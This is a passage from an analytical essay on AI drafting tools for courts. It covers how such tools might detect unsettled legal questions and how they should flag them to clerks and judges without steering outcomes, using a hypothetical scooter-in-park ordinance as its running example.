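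### Dissents and splits between courts

A tool can find dissents easily. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme estimate that US federal appeals courts have issued about 13,000 suitable 2–1 decisions since 1950. But a dissent shows that judges disagreed when they decided the case. The majority's answer then usually binds the courts below. For example, a flag based on the judges' doubts in *Deleon* would mislead a trial judge in Florida, who must follow the rulings those judges criticized.

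When courts are split, a question can be open for a judge whose own appeal court has not ruled and settled for a judge in the next state whose appeal court has. A tool's answer therefore has to depend on which court the user works for.

A case with a dissent may also raise several questions, and the judges may have disagreed about the facts or about whether the appeal was filed properly. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme left short decisions out of their test because 2–1 votes in those tend to be about simple procedural matters. A tool would have to read both opinions to find out what the judges disagreed about.

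### Repeated runs

Suppose a tool asks a model 100 times whether the park rule covers scooters, and the model answers yes 70 times and no 30 times. Entropy, a measure from information theory, turns this split into one number:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of yes answers (0.7) and p₂ is the share of no answers (0.3). The logarithm measures how surprising each answer is, in bits. An answer that comes up half the time has a surprise of one bit, and an answer that always comes up has a surprise of zero. In this example, the surprise is 0.515 bits for a yes and 1.737 bits for a no. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by how often each answer appears: 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.88 bits.

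With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0, when all runs give the same answer, to 1, when the runs split evenly. A 90–10 split gives 0.47. So 0.88 is near the top of the scale, even though the model answered yes more than twice as often as no.

Asking a model the same question only a few times can hide a split in its answers. If it answers yes 70 percent of the time, three runs will all agree in 37 percent of attempts (0.7³ + 0.3³). Software makes it easy to ask more times. Nielsen and colleagues demonstrate ChainForge, a free tool that sends many prompts to several models at once and saves the questions and answers.

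However, entropy measures how much the model's answers vary, which can differ from how much room the law leaves.

| | The model's runs agree | The model's runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **The question is settled** | The model has learned the rule and applies it | The model has not learned the rule, as when the city has since amended its ban to name scooters |
| **The question is open** | The model's training, or the one ruling in the file, favors one side every time | The model gives weight to different accepted arguments in different runs |

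A clerk who sees 100 identical answers cannot tell which cell of the left column applies. GPT-5's unanimous answers on the South Dakota standard probably belong in the lower cell. A clerk who sees a 70–30 split has the same problem with the right column.

A model can give the same answer every time to a question that divided the judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 questions from divided appeals and asked each model every question 20 times. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 89.4 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 57 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 49.6 percent. A tool that ran on Claude 3.5 and flagged a question whenever its answers differed would have missed nearly nine in ten of these questions. A tool that ran on Gemini would have flagged more of them, but only because Gemini was less consistent.

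A split between a model's answers to the same question is somewhat more informative. A legal expert reviewed pairs of these opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. They differed only in the weight given to each argument. But the questions that drew inconsistent answers mostly differed from model to model. All three models were inconsistent on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 if each model's inconsistency had been unrelated to the others'. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from the particular model, and only a little from difficulty in the question that affected all three.

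Researchers have tried to separate uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge (epistemic) from uncertainty that belongs to the question itself (aleatoric). *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports an earlier proof that measures based on repeated answers are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when the question is unambiguous. On ambiguous questions, these measures did little better than chance at predicting errors.

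*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, using 539 general-knowledge questions in three versions. One version had a single correct answer. Another had several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out a detail needed to answer the question, so the right response was to ask for it. Measured uncertainty rose when several answers were acceptable, even if the model knew them, and fell when the question left out a detail.

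The fall is the more worrying result for chambers, because a prompt that leaves out which state the park is in may get an answer that looks unusually certain. The rise is mildly encouraging, since a tool that detects open questions should react to questions with several acceptable answers. But a judge has to choose between the city and the rider, while someone asked to name a faction in a war can correctly name either one.

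One remedy is to add information and ask again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method that collects ten answers and attributes any disagreement among them to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. When the researchers clarified the questions to check the method, uncertainty fell most for those it had labeled ambiguous.

A drafting tool could do something similar by adding the full text of the park ordinance and both appeal rulings to the prompt. If the 70–30 split disappears because the ordinance defines "vehicle," the missing text caused the split. If the split remains, the legal question is more likely to be open. If the split disappears even though the ordinance doesn't define "vehicle," the model's answers may simply favor one ruling over the other, so the clerk still has to read both rulings.

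### Reworded rules

Companies that moderate online content also have to find out where a rule is unclear. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner et al., 2025) describes a method for this called binocular labeling. Someone writes a policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and has a language model rewrite it in different words with the same meaning. Software applies both versions to the same posts. People review only the posts that get different results, revise the policy to remove the ambiguity, and repeat the process until the two versions almost always agree.

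Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe Willner's similar system, which applies several paraphrases of a policy to each case. When the verdicts differ, it marks the case as borderline and returns it to the policy's writers. This is a good model for chambers because the software does not resolve the disagreement by picking the most common verdict. A drafting tool could likewise stop and refer the scooter question to the clerk.

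The method needs changes before a court could use it. A company can rewrite an unclear policy, but a judge has to decide the case under the city council's exact words. If the tool paraphrased "vehicles" as "motor-driven conveyances," it would be answering the scooter question by changing the rule. It should keep the ordinance intact and vary only the wording of the request and the order of the materials. Even then, agreement among the tool's answers would prove little. In binocular labeling, nobody reviews the posts on which both versions agree until a final check, so the main review can miss a mistake that both versions make.

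Disagreement between different models may be a better hint. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had two models apply the social network Bluesky's 177 moderation rules. On posts that one model called rude and the other safe, human reviewers agreed on the right decision in only 40 percent of cases. The models tended to cite different rules, one relying on the definition of rudeness and the other on its exceptions. Seeing the cited rules would help a clerk more than a count of verdicts, because they show where the disagreement lies.

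Agreement between models is weak evidence that a legal question is settled. The three models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another 70 to 79 percent of the time but matched the courts' results only about half the time. Arbel and Hoffman found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did. Two models that both call a scooter a vehicle may do so only because they learned from similar text.

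### A draft for each side

A tool could instead write the best argument for the city and the best argument for the rider, then compare them. If both are good, the question is probably open. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Waldon and colleagues have proposed that judges ask chatbots for the strongest arguments on both sides. Nielsen and colleagues worry that doing this in a chat window would not remove the risk of anchoring.

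Models are hard to use for detecting open questions mainly because they can argue for almost anything. If asked why a ban on vehicles in a park does not cover a commuter's car, a capable model will still produce an argument about the purpose of parks. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges reached a decision and then had a model justify it. The model's arguments always supported the judge. A tool can also make any dispute look balanced if its instructions ask for balance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately told a model to present both parties' arguments with equal strength.

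Having another model compare the drafts does not solve the problem, since the judge models that Suttle and Lillis tested often sided with the better advocate. Comparing the authorities the drafts rely on would be more useful. If each draft rests on a real ruling that the judge could lawfully follow, the clerk has good evidence that the question is open. If the draft for the commuter cites nothing that a court has accepted, its fluency should count for little. The tool is then searching for authorities again, but this time for ones that support a specific position.

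### The model's stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer. Stated confidence differs from consistency, because a model could answer yes 100 times and each time put its confidence at 60 percent. Such ratings seem least reliable where people disagree.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) examined this for grading students' work. It measured how often a model was more confident in a correct grade than in a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored 0.876 when the human graders had been unanimous and 0.620 when they had split two to one. A small Gemini model fell to 0.512 on the split grades, close to chance. The test is partly unfair to the models because it treated the majority's grade as correct, and a model may have good reason to doubt a grade that one of three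 people rejected.

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) found a similar pattern in French court decisions, where models had to detect references to legal provisions that the court did not cite explicitly. Cases on which the experts disagreed made up a third of the data but 59 to 83 percent of the false detections among the models' highest-ranked results. Every model's confidence was also further from its accuracy in those cases.

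A model may also answer "unknown" when the law is not open. In the second overruling test, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 131 of the 236 pairs, although each opinion stated the answer. GPT-5 did so for only three but wrongly answered that there was no overruling in 55 others. A tool that treated "unknown" as a sign of open law would have raised 131 false alarms with Gemini and three with GPT-5, and it would not have flagged GPT-5's 55 errors.

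### What false alarms cost

Even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct alarms if most questions are settled. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 questions are open, and that a detector catches 80 percent of these but also flags 10 percent of the settled ones. It would flag 80 open questions and 90 settled ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
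| Open | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Settled | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flags, or 47 percent, are right. If a clerk spends fifteen minutes on each flag, the 90 flags on settled questions take more than 22 hours. Clerks who find that most flags are wrong may start to dismiss the correct ones too. If only 20 of the 1,000 questions were open, the same detector would raise 114 flags, of which 16 would be right.

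Of the 830 questions the tool does not flag, 20 are open, and a clerk may assume they are settled. False alarms can also do legal harm, because a judge who is told that a binding rule is open could depart from it.

Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms. If two detectors with these error rates made their mistakes independently, they would jointly flag 64 open questions and nine settled ones, so 88 percent of flags would be right. But they would miss 36 open questions, compared with 20 for one detector alone. Their mistakes would probably not be independent, especially if both detectors used the same model.

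### Where could an answer key come from?

To measure a detector's error rates, researchers need a set of questions they already know to be open or settled. The available legal tests don't provide one. *CaseFacts*, *Validate Your Authority* and the overruling test all concern the status of a case, and a court can overrule a case without settling every question it raised.

One source of test questions is splits between appeal courts that the US Supreme Court later resolved. Each question was open for any court without a binding answer of its own until the Supreme Court's ruling settled it everywhere. Researchers could give a tool the legal materials from before and after the ruling separately, and check that it flags the question as open only with the earlier set. Because the question stays the same, a tool could not succeed just by learning which topics tend to be controversial.

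The main problem is that a model trained after the Supreme Court ruled may have learned the Court's answer. Limiting the model's search to older documents would not remove that knowledge, and changing the names in each case, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did, would help only partly. The Court also mostly takes important federal questions, so a test built this way would include few disputes like the scooter case.

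Researchers could also ask panels of lawyers which questions are open. This is expensive, and Koenecke and colleagues note that experts may dispute complex legal labels. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that lawyers are of limited use as a standard for checking a model's answers, because each may understand the law differently. A test of whether a tool can recognize open questions, however, would need to record those differences.

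Small panels of lawyers will miss some disagreement, as panels of judges do. If one lawyer in five held the minority view, a panel of five would still be unanimous about a third of the time, and the researchers would wrongly record the question as settled. They could reduce this error by also asking each lawyer whether a competent judge could reach the other answer.

*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test for content moderation, could serve as a template for a legal test. It labels each case "decidable" or "underdetermined," and a case is underdetermined if missing context could change the outcome. The answer key for a legal test would need to separate missing facts from open law. If nobody knows whether the scooter's motor was running, the judge needs evidence, and a notice about the meaning of "vehicle" would not help.

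### Is "open" itself a legal conclusion?

Any answer key that labels legal questions as open or settled has to take a position that some lawyers would dispute. Dworkin would reject the label "open" for any hard case. Courts also decide whether the law is clear. Under the American doctrine of qualified immunity, for example, officials generally do not have to pay damages for violating someone's rights unless those rights were "clearly established" at the time. Whether the law was open can then decide who wins, so a tool that answered this for the judge would favor one party.

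The way a vendor labels legal questions as open or settled would affect how its tool behaves. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the recorded outcome of a case depends on events such as a settlement or an appeal. It warns against confusing this with legal indeterminacy, but its experiments show that the way researchers treat uncertain labels can greatly change a model's behavior. Similarly, a tool built to count every dissent as proof of an open question would probably flag far more questions than one built to count only splits between courts.

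The objection is much weaker if the answer key records facts that both sides can check, such as that two appeal courts have given opposite answers and no higher court has ruled since. Dworkin could accept that the courts disagree and still insist that one of them was wrong. Researchers could then measure how often a tool finds such conflicts without deciding whether both answers are legally correct. But this key would leave out open questions that no court has answered. On those, the tool could truthfully report only that it had found no ruling.

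## What should a tool show the clerk and the judge when a question is open?

Finding two appeal rulings that disagree about scooters does little good if the tool then drafts a confident paragraph that relies on one of them. The vendor also has to decide what to show the clerk and the judge, who need different things. The clerk needs to check whether the conflict is real and whether the search missed anything. The judge needs to know where the draft makes a choice and what would follow from choosing differently.

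*Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) sets out two conditions for an interface that protects users from an AI system's mistakes. Users must be able to notice that the system has made a choice that matters, and they must have enough context to decide whether to accept it. A one-sided draft on an open question fails the first condition, because a sentence that picks one of two readings looks just like one that reports a settled rule.

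### What the clerk needs and what the judge needs

The clerk needs the opinions themselves, with links to the passages the draft relies on. She also needs a record of the search, including the databases, the cut-off date and the search terms. If she sees that the tool searched only for "scooter," she can try "motorized device." The tool should list rulings against the draft separately, because checking the draft's citations won't lead her to them.

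She also needs to hear about issues that nobody put in the prompt. Schlegel's careful instructions produced a neutral memo on a dispute that was over, and only his clerk noticed. Whatever the user asks, a tool could run through a standing list of preliminary questions, such as whether the dispute is still live and whether the officer had authority to issue the fine. It would catch only the issues that someone thought to include, so the clerk would still have to read the file.

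Some judges want the clerk's material too. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One said that a judicial assistant may research and analyze the cases, "but I will then go to the cases." Solovey and colleagues think help with drafting makes more sense in courts that hear cases first, which have many more cases and less time to write. Judges in those courts are also less likely to reopen the sources, so it matters more that the tool marks the sentences that rest on a choice.

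When rulings conflict, the most useful thing for a trial judge to know is whether any of them binds her. An appeal judge also has to think about later cases, since lower courts will apply whatever rule the opinion adopts. For example, if the court holds that anything with a motor is a vehicle, that rule also covers electric bicycles.

The judge may not learn that a question is open if the clerk settles it first. A clerk might read both scooter rulings, decide that the city has the better argument and delete the tool's notice, and the judge would then receive a draft with no sign that anyone had made a choice. The notice should therefore stay attached to its sentence until the judge has dealt with it, with the clerk's recommendation beside it if the judge wants one. A judge who works without a clerk needs the information the tool would show to either of them.

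### What a flag should contain

A flag is a notice in the tool's output that a point of law is open, with the reasons. It should start with the point in dispute, framed as a question narrow enough that the competing readings give different answers. "What is a vehicle?" is too broad, because both sides agree about cars.

The flag should also show why the question is open, because judges need different help in each case. If a word is vague, the purpose of the rule may help. If two courts disagree, the judge needs both courts' reasons. If the law leaves an amount, such as a fine, to the judge, there may be no competing readings to set out, and a list of past fines would supply the kind of number that sways judges. A tool could hold that list back until the judge has written down a provisional figure.

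For each defensible reading, the tool should give the best authority and explain what adopting that reading would commit the court to. It should also state what would settle the question and what it did not search. Without that last item, a clerk may mistake a partial search for a complete one.

### The scooter flag written out

Suppose the judge sits in the West District of an imaginary state, where only the West District's appeal court and the state's highest court bind her. A drafting tool gives her this paragraph:

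> The ordinance prohibits taking a vehicle into the park. An electric scooter has wheels and a motor and carries a person. It is well established that such a scooter is a vehicle, as the North District held in 2021. The rider argues that the council had cars in mind, but the ordinance contains no such limit. The court upholds the fine.

A clerk who checked this paragraph would find that the North District ruling exists and that the ordinance has no exception for scooters. Only the words "well established" are wrong, and they hide the choice. A flag on the third sentence could look like this:

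| Part of the flag | Content |
|---|---|
| Point in dispute | Does "vehicle" in the park ordinance cover an electric scooter? The draft assumes that it does. |
| Why it is open | The ordinance does not define the word. Two appeal courts in this state have reached opposite results, and neither ruling binds this court. |
| Reading A: a scooter is a vehicle | The North District (2021) upheld a scooter rider's fine because motors endanger people on foot. The West District (2009) gave the same reason for upholding a moped rider's fine but has not ruled on scooters. |
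| What reading A commits the court to | The same reasoning would cover electric bicycles and, without an exception, motorized wheelchairs. |
| Reading B: a scooter is not a vehicle | The South District (2023) canceled a scooter rider's fine because the rule was aimed at traffic that belongs on roads. On this reading, the moped ruling concerns heavier and faster machines. |
| What reading B commits the court to | The court would need a way to separate scooters from mopeds, such as weight or speed. The ordinance gives no figure for either. |
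| What would settle it | A ruling on scooters by the West District or the state's highest court, or a definition in a law that the ordinance adopts. The search found none of these. |
| Searched | The ordinance, the state traffic code, and published appeal rulings in this state up to December 1, 2026, for "scooter," "moped," "motorized device" and "vehicle" near "park." |
| Not searched | Unpublished rulings, trial-court rulings, other states and the city council's records. |
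| Other points | If the officer had no authority to issue the fine, the court need not reach this question. Whether the motor was running is a question of fact. |

The judge could see only the first seven rows, beside the marked sentence, while the clerk would see all ten. The flag shows that courts have reached both results, but it does not indicate that both are legally correct or include a recommendation.

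The flag is several times as long as the paragraph it comments on. That length is reasonable for the question that decides the case, but a judge would soon stop reading if every paragraph had one.

### Recommending and describing

The best evidence for leaving out a recommendation comes from an experiment on emergency calls. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people online. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied his race and religion.

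Some participants decided without AI. Others saw advice from a language model, and for some of them the researchers had deliberately biased the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag that the model had found a risk of violence.

Participants without AI showed no significant bias. Clinicians who saw the biased recommendations had 1.54 times higher odds of calling the police on African-American men than on white men, and the recommendations affected the other participants similarly. When the same biased advice came as a flag, the difference disappeared. The table shows how much each kind of advice to call the police raised the odds that a participant did so, with 1 meaning no effect.

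| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

A biased recommendation would lead a clinician who would otherwise have called the police half the time to call about 74 percent of the time. Of the flags, only the unbiased model's had a statistically significant effect, and only on clinicians. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because there were unreasonably many.

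So the wording of advice can matter a great deal, even to trained people. The participants, though, were choosing between two emergency services in an online survey, not interpreting a statute over several weeks. The flags also reduced the influence of both good and bad advice. That is a drawback when the advice can be right, but on an open legal question the tool has no correct answer to pass on, so the judge loses much less.

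### Order, length and tone

A flag without a recommendation can still favor one side. In the scooter flag, a judge may give Reading A more weight because it comes first. The language models that Suttle and Lillis tested changed some of their answers when the parties' order changed, and judges might do the same.

The obvious remedy is to randomize the order of the readings. Suppose 200 judges face the scooter question and would split evenly, except that ten of them switch to whichever reading is listed first. If the flag always lists the city's reading first, the city wins 110 cases and the rider 90. If the order is random, about five judges switch each way and the total stays at 100 each, but ten judges have still changed their minds because of the layout. Randomizing keeps a tool from pushing a whole court system in one direction, but it doesn't help a rider whose reading was listed second.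 Listing the rulings by date would be easier to explain, but it would always favor whichever court ruled first.

The length of each summary can sway the reader in the same way. If the city's reading gets a paragraph and the rider's gets a sentence, the rider's looks like an afterthought. A tool can easily enforce equal word limits and link to the full opinions. Tone is harder to control. "The South District held" and "the South District took the view" describe the same act, but the second makes it sound weaker. A template could use the same verbs for every court and quote each court's own reason. Nobody appears to have tested rotation, word limits or fixed wording on judges, so the case for them rests on general research on anchoring and framing.

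### "Majority view" and other labels

A label such as "majority view" can act as a recommendation. Suppose courts in five states treat scooters as vehicles and courts in two do not. The label would be accurate, but if four of the five courts had just cited the first one, only one court would have made an argument for that view. A judge may legitimately care how many courts agree, so the flag should give that number and how many of those courts gave reasons of their own.

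Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by removing information about the source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of how people use AI explanations, left out how credible each source was to limit the effect of familiarity and personal bias. A legal tool can't do that, because a court's rank is part of what gives its ruling weight. But it can state the rank in a fixed form, such as "binding here" or "not binding here," and leave out adjectives like "leading" and "influential."

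A confidence percentage, which vendors may also want to add, could mislead a judge when the question is open. If reading A had "72 percent" next to it, a judge could easily think that 72 percent of the law favors the city. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing an AI system's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while longer written explanations made little difference. That benefit depends on there being a right answer.

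Other scores have the same problem. Posner and Saran describe research that turned possible meanings of a contract term into numbers and measured how close each was to the term. "Heavy rainfall" was closer to "flood" than "burst pipe" was. A clerk might find that interesting, but if a tool showed it when flagging an insurance dispute, it would look like a ruling for the insurer.

### Weak readings and too many flags

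Giving two readings equal space can make a weak argument look strong. If a rule bans vehicles from a park and a commuter drives a car across the grass, a tool that always sets out two readings will include one in which a car is not a vehicle. The vendor could prevent this by having the tool show a reading only if it rests on an authority the judge could lawfully follow.

That rule would disadvantage the first person to raise a new argument. Before any court had ruled on scooters, the rider would have had no authority directly supporting her, and the flag would have left out her reading. A fairer version would put such arguments on a separate line, labeled as ones that no court found in the search has accepted or rejected. The judge could then see that the argument is new without mistaking it for an established position.

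Too many flags can also make judges miss the important ones. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Detectors of open questions will raise false alarms, which would add to the problem. A tool could show the judge only the flags that could change the result or the wording of the rule, and leave the rest on the clerk's list. In the scooter case, a flag about the missing fine for scooters would reach the judge only if she was likely to uphold the fine.

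The tool could also steer the decision through this filter. If the software decided which flags mattered, it could hide the one that would have helped the rider. The clerk should decide instead, and the judge should be able to open the full list. A count of hidden flags at the top of the page would remind her that the list exists.

### Side-by-side answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose interfaces that present several interpretations side by side, give a short reason for each, and show where they differ. Users could switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives," or ask for a stricter or looser reading. They have not tested these ideas.

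The tool's default setting would matter more than the option to change it, because a clerk who does not suspect that the meaning of "vehicle" is open has no reason to ask for alternatives. A tool that starts with its best guess would therefore fail the people who most need to see the other answer. For legal research, the tool should show alternatives by default wherever its search finds conflicting rulings.

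Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest having a model compare a new case with earlier examples, much as a judge reasons from precedent. This would suit the scooter case, but the choice of examples would largely determine the answer. A scooter looks like a vehicle when compared with a moped and a bicycle, and much less like one when compared with a truck and a wheelchair. The clerk would need to see who picked the examples and be able to add her own.

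Nielsen and colleagues built working displays with existing software and tried them on Judge Newsom's questions. In March 2025 they used ChainForge to ask two models ten times each whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned toward yes twice, while Google's Gemini 1.5 leaned toward no all ten times. Anyone looking at the twenty answers together would have seen that the models disagreed.

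They also showed how much the layout matters. For his other question, the meaning of "physically restrained," they collected thirty answers and used software to find matching sentences. One view colors the matching sentences to bring out the shared definition, and another fades the repeated words to bring out the differences. The same thirty answers could lead a judge to think the models agreed in the first view and disagreed in the second. Nielsen and colleagues recommend offering several views.

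These are demonstrations, and nobody has measured how judges would respond to them. Nielsen and colleagues also cite evidence that consistent wrong answers can lead people to doubt their own correct beliefs. A tool should therefore show the grid of model answers to the clerk, as a hint about where to research, and show the judge what courts have held.

Another tool they discuss, CorpusStudio, can show users up to fifty similar sentences from earlier documents as they write. It disables copying so that writers compare the examples instead of settling on one. Swoopes and colleagues showed it to 22 legal professionals, along with two reading tools, to learn whether and how they would use them. A version built on judicial opinions could show a judge how differently courts have worded a rule. The interviews were about how well the tools fit people's work, so they don't show whether CorpusStudio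 would reduce anchoring.

### Evidence for and against each option

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem. Most decision aids recommend an answer and then explain it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed that they instead help people test the options they are considering. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely conditions, keeps several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and lists the evidence for and against each.

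The scooter flag has nearly the same structure but serves a different purpose. A doctor weighing evidence about a lesion is looking for a fact that a laboratory can usually confirm. The judge may find that the evidence supports both readings and still have to choose between them, so the flag lists what each reading would commit the court to.

*A Beautiful Mind* (2025) makes a related proposal, that reasoning tools should stop before the conclusion and leave it to the user. It points out that a final recommendation can make people rely on AI too little as well as too much.

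Once a judge has reached a provisional view, it could be useful for a tool to list only the points against that view. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares this design with one that lists the points for and against every answer. If the judge leaned toward the city, the tool would show her the South District's reasons and the problem with wheelchairs. If she leaned toward the rider, it would show her the city's arguments. The tool would not favor either party, but it could unsettle a judge who was right the first time.

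### Asking for the judge's view first

A tool can also make people think before they see the AI's answer, an approach called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people and found that they reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the designs also made people rely less on correct advice, so people using them did not differ significantly overall from people working without AI. This is a reason to show a judge binding rulings at once and hold back only the tool's draft on the open point.

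Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. *Who Does What?* notes that some researchers have found forcing designs make automation bias worse. *AI Watchdog* also reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Checking cannot settle an open question, so adding an explanation to a recommendation is unlikely to keep the judge from over-relying on it.

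The experiment closest to legal drafting involved ordinary writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI system's plan and draft for each task, some with deliberate errors. Before the final review, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider how changing a key step would affect the result, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

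The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, significantly less than the group that considered changes but not significantly less than the control group. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions appeared to make feedback less accurate than no prompt at all. So the experiment doesn't establish that the prompt helped. People rated doing both exercises most helpful, but the combination did not significantly improve their accuracy. This suggests that courts shouldn't choose a design just because its users like it. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

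"What does this paragraph assume?" is still a good question to ask about the scooter draft, because the draft assumes that a scooter is a vehicle. But there is only weak evidence that such a prompt changes what people do.

Judges have their own reasons for deciding before they consult an AI tool. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel warns that a model tends to argue for whatever conclusion the question implies. This helps an advocate but can strengthen a judge's existing bias, and a judge who turns to AI before reviewing the record may let it shape her analysis. He suggests that judges start with issues they already know the answer to.

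His warning also applies to a tool that asks for the judge's view first. If the software passes that view to the model, the model may simply agree with it, as some of the models did when users disputed their answers. The software should keep the view out of the prompt and save it where the judge can compare it with her final decision.

The tool could then draft only after the judge has chosen a reading. The draft could still settle other questions for her. If she rules for the city, it might treat every device with a motor as a vehicle, or only those faster than a walking pace. The tool therefore needs to mark such choices in the draft. The judge would also lose some of the protection that Milner sees in writing, because she would not have tested her view by setting out the reasons herself. She might regain part of it by asking the tool for the best passage against her ruling.

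Nobody appears to have tried any of these designs on judges deciding open questions. But according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), judges in England and Wales now have access to Microsoft Copilot, and deployment is well ahead of independent evidence about its effects.

### "I need an answer, not a menu"

Many judges would find a draft more useful than a flag that the question is open, and courts are already buying tools that write first drafts. About six civil judges in Los Angeles are using Learned Hand to summarize motions and draft tentative rulings, guided by samples of each judge's writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). A draft in the judge's own style is convenient, but it may be harder for the judge to recognize as someone else's choice. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*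 (2026) reported that the tool could later produce tentative decisions on petitions from prisoners who argue that racial bias affected their conviction or sentence.

Time pressure is the strongest argument for drafts, and on settled questions a direct answer helps. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues describe a tool they built for debt cases in which the defendant never responded. It checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the debt is too old, and gives a yes-or-no recommendation on each with quotations from the file. In a study with 66 law students, those who used it were 5.6 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster. Court staff may have as little as four minutes for a case, so a page of competing readings would not help them.

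Nearly all of those questions had answers. When law students marked 200 such cases to build the answer key, they chose "Unclear" only 23 times out of 8,400. But a checklist can still contain an open question. Several judges at the court were considering a stricter reading of the hearsay requirement, the rule about which secondhand statements count as evidence. A tool that marks that requirement "Satisfied" applies the looser reading. One flag for the judges who set the checklist would be enough, and it wouldn't slow staff down.

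For other cases, the tool should answer the settled questions directly and flag only the open ones. If a judge decided twenty motions a week and four of them depended on an open point, spending ten minutes on each flag would take her forty minutes. A judge who wants a recommendation can still ask her clerk, or ask the tool after she has written down her own view. In California, where judges often publish tentative rulings before a hearing, she could also include the flag in the tentative ruling and let the lawyers argue about it.

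### Judges who think the law has an answer

A judge who believes in applying rules as written may object that the word "vehicle" settles the scooter case and that the tool was wrong to flag the question as open. A follower of Dworkin may agree that the case is hard but deny that the judge is free to choose the outcome. Either could reasonably reject a tool that reported that the law gives no answer.

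The scooter flag avoids that claim. The first judge can start with the row on what would settle the question, which points her to definitions in the text. If she finds the text clear, she can close the flag and record why. The judge who follows Dworkin can use the two readings as candidates for the right answer. Both judges need to know about the South District's ruling, if only to explain why it was wrong.

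This reply is most convincing when courts have disagreed. If no court has ruled and the flag rests only on a model's ability to argue both sides, the first judge's objection is much stronger. In that case the tool should report only that it found no ruling and let her decide whether the text is clear.

### Does candor weaken a ruling?

Judges rarely admit that a case could have gone the other way, and they may have good reason. A losing party who reads that the judge had a choice may conclude that the result depended on who was judging. Lawyers could also quote the admission on appeal.

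A flag tells the judge that she is making a choice, and she can then decide how much of that, if any, to explain in the opinion. Admitting there that the question was open would usually do little harm on appeal, because American appeal courts generally decide questions of law afresh. Courts already publish disagreements. The judges whom Solovey and colleagues interviewed valued having several judges on a panel partly because it allows for different opinions, and one mentioned Supreme Court rulings decided by three votes to two. Those rulings bind lower courts just as unanimous ones do.

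One of the same judges said a trial should leave the losing side feeling that they had a fair hearing and understand the reasons for the result, even if they disagree with those reasons. The scooter rider is more likely to feel that way if the opinion explains why the judge did not follow the South District than if it calls the point well established. If she later found the South District's ruling herself, that claim would look careless or dishonest.

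## How could a court test whether a tool pushes outcomes?

A tool could have well-designed flags and still produce drafts that favor cities over residents. A clerk can't see this in a single draft, so a court has to compare many drafts, and then compare what judges decide with and without the tool.

A tool's lean is the share of its drafts on open questions that favor one side, compared with a reference such as past decisions. Its steering effect is how much it changes the share of rulings for that side. A tool with a strong lean has no steering effect if judges ignore its drafts. A court can measure the lean before it buys the tool, but it can measure the steering effect only by observing judges.

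### Paired tests before purchase

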